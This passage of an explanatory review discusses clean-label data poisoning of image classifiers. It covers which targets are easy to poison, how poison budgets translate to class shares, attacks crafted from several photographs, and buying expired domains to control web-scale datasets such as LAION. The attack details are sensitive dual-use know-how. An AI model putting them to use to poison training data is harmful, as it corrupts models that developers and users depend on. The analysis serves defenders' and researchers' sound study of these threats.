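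They then attacked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, using every poison class and training 72,000 victim networks. For airplanes, the attack succeeded on 47.28% of attempts against high-EPA targets and 93.83% against low-EPA ones. The gap was smaller for cats and dogs, which were easy to poison whether their EPA was high or low. Clean networks classify only 83% of cats and 86% of dogs correctly, compared with more than 90% for every other class.

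Some of the successes on low-EPA targets could be ordinary errors, since clean networks often misclassify these images. But a network gives the target only one label, which can match at most one of the nine poison classes. Ordinary errors could therefore explain success in no more than 11% of the attacks on a target, far less than the 47-point gap between the two groups of airplanes.

A test with a frozen feature extractor largely avoids this problem, because it included only targets that all 100 clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Here, EPA is the networks' confidence in the true class, averaged over training. With a 1% budget, feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA targets and 28.4% of low-EPA ones. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%, respectively.

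In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues had more success with airplanes that the clean network classified with low confidence. EPA can distinguish between targets with similar final confidence. With birds as the poison class, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on airplanes with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time on those with an average of 0.925, although the clean networks' average confidence was above 99.8% for both groups. Xu and colleagues chose low-EPA airplanes with confidence above 98%, so this test doesn't show how well confidence predicts success across all targets.

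EPA was a much weaker predictor when Xu and colleagues drew targets at random. Its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.144, so a linear relationship would explain about 2% of the variation. Comparing the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images out of 1,000 overstates how well EPA predicts success for the images in between. The correlation may also be weak because many attacks always succeed, which leaves less variation to predict.

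EPA was also significantly less predictive on TinyImageNet, according to the 2026 revision of the paper. The first version had claimed that it worked there, based on four high-EPA and four low-EPA images from one class. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks separate the dataset's 200 classes less cleanly, which makes their predictions during training less stable.

Calculating EPA is also difficult for a defender because it requires the target's true label. The revision tests a substitute, the share of predictions that go to the networks' most common answer. Among the 40% of CIFAR-10 test images with the most consistent predictions, that answer was correct for 98%, but among all test images it was correct for only 80%. An image that networks consistently misclassify would look safe by this measure.

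### How many poisons hard and easy targets need

With a 1% budget, gradient matching succeeds on nearly all dogs, so Xu and colleagues lowered the budget to see whether EPA would separate them:

| Budget | Poisons | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | 66% |

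Fifty poisons were enough for 66% success on the easy dogs. If success rises linearly between the budgets in the table, the hard dogs needed about 190 poisons to reach the same rate, nearly four times as many. This estimate is rough because the rates seem to come from only ten targets per group and eight networks per target.

The 2026 revision reports a similar test on the ten highest-EPA (easy) and ten lowest-EPA (hard) images in CIFAR-10. The success rate on the easy targets was 70% with 50 poisons, 98% with 125 and 100% with 500. On the hard targets, it was 64% with 500 poisons, 70% with 750, 78% with 1,000, 71% with 1,500 and 73% with 2,500. The hard targets therefore needed about 15 times as many poisons to reach 70%.

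Success did not noticeably improve beyond 1,000 poisons, even at 2,500, which is half of the training images in a class. With so few targets, the 9-point rise between 500 and 2,500 poisons could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger budget can't fully compensate for a hard target. That conclusion applies to gradient matching under these conditions, where Geiping and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from budgets above 1%. A different attack might benefit more from the extra poisons. Some of the success on the easy targets may also be ordinary error, since clean networks get these images wrong most often.

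In transfer learning, extra poisons do help bullseye polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the additional poisons rarely surrounded the target any better, because the attack's objective stayed about the same. When clean images of the target's true class lay close enough to the target to defeat the attack, the victim usually classified a few of the poisons as that class too, so those poisons no longer helped. Adding poisons made them more likely to outnumber the clean neighbors. This suggests that the number of poisons a hard target needs depends partly on which clean images the victim has, which an attacker often can't know.

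### The choice of poison class

Success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues compared the nine poison classes for each class of target, using the same high-EPA and low-EPA images. For airplane targets, gradient matching succeeded 57% of the time with the hardest poison class and 74% with the easiest. For ships, the range was 67% to 93%, and for cats it was narrower, at 92% to 99%.

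Before making this comparison, they removed every pair of target and poison class for which at least one of the 100 clean networks already classified the target as the poison class at the end of training. This removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs, or 13%. Without this step, a poison class could look easy simply because networks often confuse it with the target's class.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested bullseye polytope on all 90 class pairs and found an average success rate of 40.83%. The poison class affected the success rate more than the target's class did. The rate ranged from 16% when the poison class was airplane to 58% when it was truck. Across target classes, it ranged from 33% for cats to 44% for deer.

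Success rates varied even more between individual pairs of classes. Attacks meant to get frogs classified as ships succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, while attacks meant to get ships classified as frogs failed in all 40. Each result comes from only five target images, tested on eight networks. When Aghakhani and colleagues used 50 frog images, including the original five, the success rate with ship as the poison class was only 47.25%. The first five frogs were unusually easy targets, and testing them on more networks would not have revealed that.

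### Poisoning distance and the budget lower bound

A target's EPA is the same whichever poison class the attacker chooses, so Xu and colleagues propose two other measures that take the poison class into account.

The first, poisoning distance, is the size of the smallest single training step that makes a clean network give the target the poison class:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : F(x^t,\, \theta - \eta\, g^t) \text{ gives } y^{\text{adv}}\}$$

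Here $\theta$ is the clean network's weights and $g^t$ is the gradient from training on the target with the wrong label, the same gradient that gradient matching is designed to reproduce. To find $\delta$, the algorithm doubles the step until the label changes, then narrows the range by bisection. If a step of 0.08 leaves the label unchanged and a step of 0.12 changes it, the next trial is 0.10. Testing all nine poison classes on one network takes 1.3 seconds and requires no training data, so people could check their own photographs against a public model.

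The name is slightly misleading because $\delta$ is a step size, and the distance the weights move is $\delta$ times the length of the gradient, which differs between targets. A single step also leaves out the clean images, which would keep pushing the target back towards its own class during real training. Bisection is sure to find the smallest successful step only if every larger step also succeeds, which may not be true for a deep network.

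The second measure, the budget lower bound, estimates how many poisons it would take to hold the network at the weights that this step reaches. It relies on a 2023 theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu. The idea is that training settles only where the gradients of all the training images cancel out. Suppose there are $n$ clean images with average gradient $\bar{g}$, and $P$ poisons with gradients $g_j$. At weights $w$ where training has settled,

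$$n\,\bar{g} + \sum_{j=1}^{P} g_j = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\,\langle w, \bar{g}\rangle = -\sum_{j=1}^{P} \langle w, g_j\rangle$$

For a linear classifier with two classes and the usual logistic loss, each term $-\langle w, g_j\rangle$ equals $t/(1+e^{t})$, where $t$ is the classifier's score for the poison's own label. Whatever image the attacker chooses, this quantity can't exceed about 0.278. The poisons can therefore balance the clean images only if

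$$\frac{P}{n} \;\geq\; \frac{\langle w, \bar{g}\rangle}{0.278}$$

If $\langle w, \bar{g}\rangle$ were 0.002, for instance, the attacker would need at least 0.72% as many poisons as there are clean images. For $c$ classes, Xu and colleagues use the general form

$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p, \bar{g}\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\big((c-1)/e\big)},\; 0\right\}$$

where $w_p$ is the set of weights after the poisoning step and $\mathcal{W}$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $xe^x$. The denominator is 0.278 for two classes and about 1.10 for ten.

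Lu, Kamath and Yu proved the theorem for linear models with two classes, so $\tau$ is only a heuristic for a ten-class ResNet-18. Even for a linear model, $\tau$ would be the minimum for only one set of weights, and the attacker can use any weights that misclassify the target. The theorem also describes training that has fully converged, while the victim models stopped training after 40 epochs. Xu and colleagues report average values of $\tau$ for the hardest and easiest poison classes that run from 0.04% to 0.34% of the training set, or roughly 20 to 170 images. These figures may help rank attacks by difficulty, but a defender can't treat them as a safe number of poisons.

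The two measures were moderately good at identifying the harder poison class. Xu and colleagues calculated both for the hardest and easiest poison class in each of ten target classes. Each measure ranked the pair correctly for eight target classes. Poisoning distance failed for cats and horses, and the budget lower bound failed for dogs and horses. Random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. The differences between the hardest and easiest classes were small compared with the variation between images. For airplanes, the average distance was 0.119 for the hardest poison class and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030.

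Both measures ranked images better than EPA did within the high-EPA and low-EPA groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that a defender could use EPA to find vulnerable images, then use the other two to see which wrong labels are most likely. They acknowledge that an attacker could use the same measures to pick easy targets.

### Why the average was higher than on the benchmark

The 78.94% average is 34 points above the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues report for the same attack, architecture and budget. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because their figure comes from 100 random targets and has a standard error of 5 points.

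The perturbation bound is the most likely cause. The benchmark uses a bound of 8. Xu and colleagues don't give a bound in their description of the experimental settings, but they ran the code published by Geiping and colleagues. The main CIFAR-10 experiments by Geiping and colleagues used a bound of 16 and succeeded about 90% of the time. When He and colleagues lowered the bound from 16 to 8 with 100 poisons, the success rate fell by more than half.

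Training length probably doesn't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues trained their victim networks for 40 epochs, while the benchmark uses 200. But in the EPIC experiments, at a bound of 8, undefended networks were easier to poison after longer training, so Xu and colleagues' shorter training should have lowered their average. At a bound of 16, He and colleagues found that longer training made poisoning only slightly harder.

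Augmentation could matter if the two experiments handled it differently. The benchmark's victim models are trained with random crops and flips, while Xu and colleagues don't mention augmentation when describing their settings. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, augmentation sharply reduced success only when the attacker hadn't prepared for it.

Using airplanes as targets probably didn't raise the average, because they were among the hardest targets in Xu and colleagues' own comparison. Even the most effective poison class succeeded against airplanes only 74% of the time, the lowest best result for any of the ten target classes. None of these studies changed one condition at a time to explain the gap between 78.94% and 45%.

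### When the deployed photograph is different

In all these experiments, the attacker has the exact image that the network will classify. In the luggage example, the security camera would take a new photograph. Schwarzschild and colleagues had no other photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they approximated a new one by flipping the target horizontally after making the poisons. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and convex polytope's from 88% to 40%.

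They treat these rates as upper bounds because they assume a new photograph would differ more than a mirror image. That assumption doesn't always hold, since mirroring moves almost every pixel, whereas a second photograph from nearly the same position might change much less. The victim networks also trained without random flips. Training with flips teaches a network to treat mirrored copies alike, so poisons made for one version might then work better on the other. The test didn't include bullseye polytope or gradient matching.

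An attacker who has the object can photograph it several times. Aghakhani and colleagues adapted bullseye polytope for this case by replacing the target's features with the average over $N$ photographs:

$$f_i(x^t) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i(x^t_n)$$

The attack centers the poisons' features on the average features of the target photographs in each surrogate $f_i$. If the two averages match exactly and the last layer is linear, the photographs and the poisons have the same average score. This doesn't guarantee success on every photograph. If three photographs scored 4, 1 and −2 for the poison class, their average would be 1, but the attack would still fail on the third.

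The experiment used a dataset of 20 cars, each photographed every 3 to 4 degrees through a full rotation. Aghakhani and colleagues shrank the photographs to the size of CIFAR-10 images and kept the 14 cars that clean networks classified correctly more than 90% of the time. The networks most often mislabeled cars as ships, so the team chose frog as the poison class to avoid counting ordinary errors as successes. They made five poisons from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 evenly spaced photographs of a car and tested them on photographs from the remaining angles.

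With a frozen feature extractor, crafting the bullseye polytope attack from five photographs of the target instead of one raised its success on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.56%. When the victim trained every layer, the same change improved the three-draw version of the attack by 12 points. With five photographs, bullseye polytope also beat convex polytope by 14 points and ran 59 times faster.

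Even with one photograph, the attack worked on about a third of the unseen angles, much better than feature collision did on mirrored targets. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the car experiment used a different attack, many surrogates and different images.

The car experiment is still easier for the attacker than a real deployment in some ways. Five evenly spaced photographs are 72 degrees apart, so no test image was more than 36 degrees from one the attacker had used. All the pictures of a car came from the same rotation, so they probably varied little in lighting, distance or background. At 32 by 32 pixels, they also lost much of the detail that could distinguish one from another.

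Several photographs of one object may also be easier to target than several unrelated images. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient matching became much less successful as they added random targets from the same class, even when they increased the poison budget in proportion. In their main comparison, Aghakhani and colleagues used five poisons however many photographs they used. They report that adding poisons had a similar effect with one photograph or several, but they give figures only for one.

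## How many poisoned images an attacker could place

In the experiments behind the earlier sections' success rates, researchers added the poisons directly to the training set under the correct label, so those rates don't measure whether an attacker could place that many. A real attacker has to post or alter images where the victim will collect them, and in most of these attacks all the images have to end up in one class. A budget stated as a share of the whole training set, such as 1% or 0.1%, is a poor guide to how hard that is.

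### From a share of the dataset to a share of the class

Suppose a dataset has $N$ images in $c$ classes of equal size, and all $P$ poisons come from one class. That class has $N/c$ images, so the poisons' share of it is

$$\frac{P}{N/c} = c \times \frac{P}{N}$$

or the number of classes times their share of the dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisons | Share of dataset | Share of poison class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
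| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 1% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 250 | 0.25% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 0.004% | about 4% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 640 | 0.05% | about 50% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,280 | 0.1% | about 100% |

A 1% poisoning budget equals a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10 and a whole class on CIFAR-100. If He et al. took all their CIFAR-100 poisons from one class, their 1% test left the victim model with no clean examples of that class. That may be why cutting the budget to 0.2% reduced the attack's success much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

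ImageNet's classes have between 732 and 1,300 training images each. For each test, Geiping and colleagues drew a poison class at random, then picked random training images from it. Their 0.05% budget, which succeeded in 80% of cases, therefore altered about half the images in the largest classes and would alter 87% of those in the smallest. A 0.1% budget covers nearly every image in the largest classes and exceeds the number in the smaller ones. They don't explain what the attack does when the budget exceeds the class size.

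The same was true in the Google Cloud AutoML test. The service accepted at most a million images, so Geiping and colleagues uploaded no more than 950 from each class. With a 0.1% poisoning budget, essentially every Labrador retriever image in the upload was poisoned.

An attacker who can only post new pictures has a harder task than the attacker in these experiments. The ImageNet tests replace clean images with poisons, whereas posting new pictures leaves the clean ones in place. Replacing 640 images in a class of 1,280 poisons half the class. An attacker who adds pictures instead needs 1,280 poisons to reach half, because 640 would make up only a third of the enlarged class.

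### The same percentage in larger and smaller datasets

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a percentage is enough to describe a budget by keeping the poisons at 1% and varying the size of the training set. They first ran each attack in roughly its original setup, with feature collision against an AlexNet whose layers were all trained and convex polytope against a ResNet-18 with a frozen extractor. They also ran both attacks under the benchmark's transfer-learning rules, with a bound of 8.

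| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision, own setup | Convex polytope, own setup | Feature collision, benchmark | Convex polytope, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% | 2% | 19% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 47% | 100% | 14% | 29% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 67% | 98% | 22% | 33% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 25,000 | not tested | not tested | 14% | 2% |
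| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 18% | 4% |

In each attack's own setup, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78% as the training set grew, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. The printed standard errors imply about 50 trials for each rate, enough to establish both trends. The attacks' ranking reverses between 500 and 50,000 training images, but these rates don't show which attack is stronger because the victim models and the limits on the poisons differed.

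The setups may also not exactly match those of the earlier reproductions. With five poisons among 500 images, convex polytope succeeded in every trial here, compared with 88% when the same researchers reproduced the original attack.

Under the benchmark rules, the convex polytope attack worked most often with 25 poisoned images and almost never with 250 or more. The success rate of feature collision showed no clear trend beyond the smallest training set.

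The number of poisons doesn't predict success either. With 250 poisons among 25,000 images, feature collision succeeded 14% of the time and convex polytope 2%. In the benchmark's separate budget experiment, with 250 poisons among 2,500 images, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time and convex polytope 49%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain these patterns, but the way the attacks work suggests some reasons. A larger training set gives the victim more clean images of the target's own class, and some of them will lie closer to the target in feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues found that such neighbors defeat bullseye polytope, and these neighbors probably weaken convex polytope too. Extra poisons may make up for them in feature collision but not in convex polytope, which also gained less from extra poisons in the budget experiment.

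A larger training set is also harder for the last layer to fit, as Shafahi and colleagues warned. ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image, which is enough to fit all 500 images in the smallest set but perhaps not every poison in a set of 50,000 images.

Training length may explain why feature collision improved with more training images in its own setup. The victim always trained for 20 epochs in batches of 128, or 80 weight updates with 500 training images and about 7,800 with 50,000. The 80 small updates may not change the network's features enough for the attack to work.

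Describing a poisoning budget therefore requires at least the number of poisoned images, the size of the training set and the number of images in the poison class. Even then, a result from one attack or training method may not hold for another.

### How much one website supplies

To estimate how large a share of a class one attacker could control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied 8.3 images on average, ranging from 5 for "frog" to 14 for "dog". The benchmark's CIFAR-10 attacker controls a tenth of a class, and only "dog" had a single source that supplied more than that. The two largest sources together supplied more than a tenth of the results for every class except "frog", where they supplied nine images. The five largest together supplied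 between 20 and 36 images.

An attacker who poisons part of one class controls a much smaller share of the dataset when there are many classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues calculate that a tenth of one ImageNet class is about 130 images, or 0.01% of the dataset. They describe this as far smaller than the percentages in the poisoning literature.

If the largest source supplied 5–14% of an ImageNet class, it would have roughly 65 to 180 images, well short of the 640 used to reach the 80% success rate. That would be enough for the later attack by Souri and colleagues, which used 50 or 100 generated images, but that attack also required a diffusion model trained on much of the victim's data.

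The search results give only a rough estimate of how many images an attacker could place. A source's share of the first 100 results may differ from its share of the thousands of images in a real dataset. Many people may upload pictures to the same website, so one contributor may not control all the images that come from it. An attacker can also post on several websites, which would make the largest source's share an underestimate.

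The victim may not collect every image an attacker posts. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who posts 1,000 poisoned images on social media and a victim who scrapes only 300 of them. At that rate, getting 640 into the training set would take more than 2,100 posts. Their random-deletion test removed clean and poisoned images at the same rate, so it doesn't cover an attacker whose posts are less likely to be collected than other people's.

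### Buying control of a web-scale dataset

An attacker can replace many images in some datasets by buying expired domain names. The curators of these datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions or labels, and users download the pictures themselves. Whoever buys an expired domain can serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning because the user downloads something other than what the curator saw.

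"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains that had hosted their images. In May and August 2022, the researchers used two data centers to look up every domain, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, and ranked those by images per dollar.

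| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
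| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The buyable shares are minimums, and the last column is each share multiplied by the size of its dataset. (The paper's main text gives a range of 0.02–0.79%, which doesn't match its table.) The first three datasets contain faces labeled with people's names, and the rest pair pictures with captions taken automatically from web pages. Three datasets released in 2023 had minimum buyable shares of 0.01% or 0.02%.

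Using prices from July 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimate that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, which for LAION-400M is about 41,000 images. In a conference talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini says that the expired domains he bought gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request instead of serving poisoned images. By logging the requests, they identified more than 800 dataset downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They could not have poisoned copies downloaded before the domains were bought.

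Carlini and colleagues also studied temporary edits to Wikipedia, timed so that an official snapshot would record them before moderators reversed them. They estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The estimate covers only articles, so it doesn't measure how much of any image dataset an attacker could edit.

### Whether the images fall in the right class

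The images an attacker buys may belong to many classes, so the share of a dataset that an attacker can buy is not directly comparable with a poison budget. If the images are spread evenly, the attacker controls the same share of each class as of the whole dataset. Buying 0.05% of a dataset the size of ImageNet would give the attacker 640 images, as many as the successful attack used, but on average less than one per class.

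An attacker can do better by choosing domains for their content. Carlini and colleagues showed that this is possible in LAION-400M for at least some classes. They picked ten ImageNet classes, such as "apple", whose names appeared in at least 1,000 captions linked to cheap, buyable domains. They then selected 1,000 of those images per class while keeping the total cost of the domains for all ten classes within $1,000. Each set of 1,000 is about 0.00025% of the dataset. (The appendix says 0.000025%, a misplaced decimal point.)

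These ten classes aren't a random sample, since the researchers chose names that occurred often enough. A picture with "apple" in its caption may show a computer, and a victim who sorts the pictures into classes could discard it. A thousand images under the attacker's control could make up anywhere from a tiny part to most of a class, depending on how many other pictures the victim collects for it.

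The experiment also doesn't show that clean-label poisons would work at this scale. For each class, Carlini and colleagues replaced all 1,000 pictures with copies of a single unrelated target image and left the captions unchanged, which amounts to adding the target with the wrong label. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, on the altered dataset, and it gave the chosen wrong label to six of the ten targets. The attack worked because nobody checked whether the downloaded pictures matched their captions. An attacker who expects no such check has little reason to limit themselves to clean-label poisons.

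If someone does check the pictures, a clean-label attacker could serve slightly altered versions of the originals. Some automated checks could miss these, but comparing each image's cryptographic hash with the curator's would expose any poison, because a hash is a short code that changes if even one pixel does. Six of the datasets now come with such hashes, and Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download tool an option to verify them.

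A strict hash check also rejects harmless changes, because website owners often resize or re-encode their pictures. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023 matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard most of the dataset. COYO-700M provides perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could design images to pass a perceptual hash check. A poison within a bound of 8 might pass without special effort.

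The same difficulty limits what is known about past attacks. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found no sign of poisoning in CC-3M or LAION-400M. They could detect any change to the CC-3M images because they had the original files. For LAION-400M they had only feature vectors from a CLIP model, which a faint perturbation made for a different network might have left almost unchanged.

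The prices and shares in this study date from 2022 and 2023 and will have changed since. Older datasets had more images on expired domains, so the share an attacker could buy may have grown as the datasets aged. Users who verify hashes are no longer exposed to altered files.
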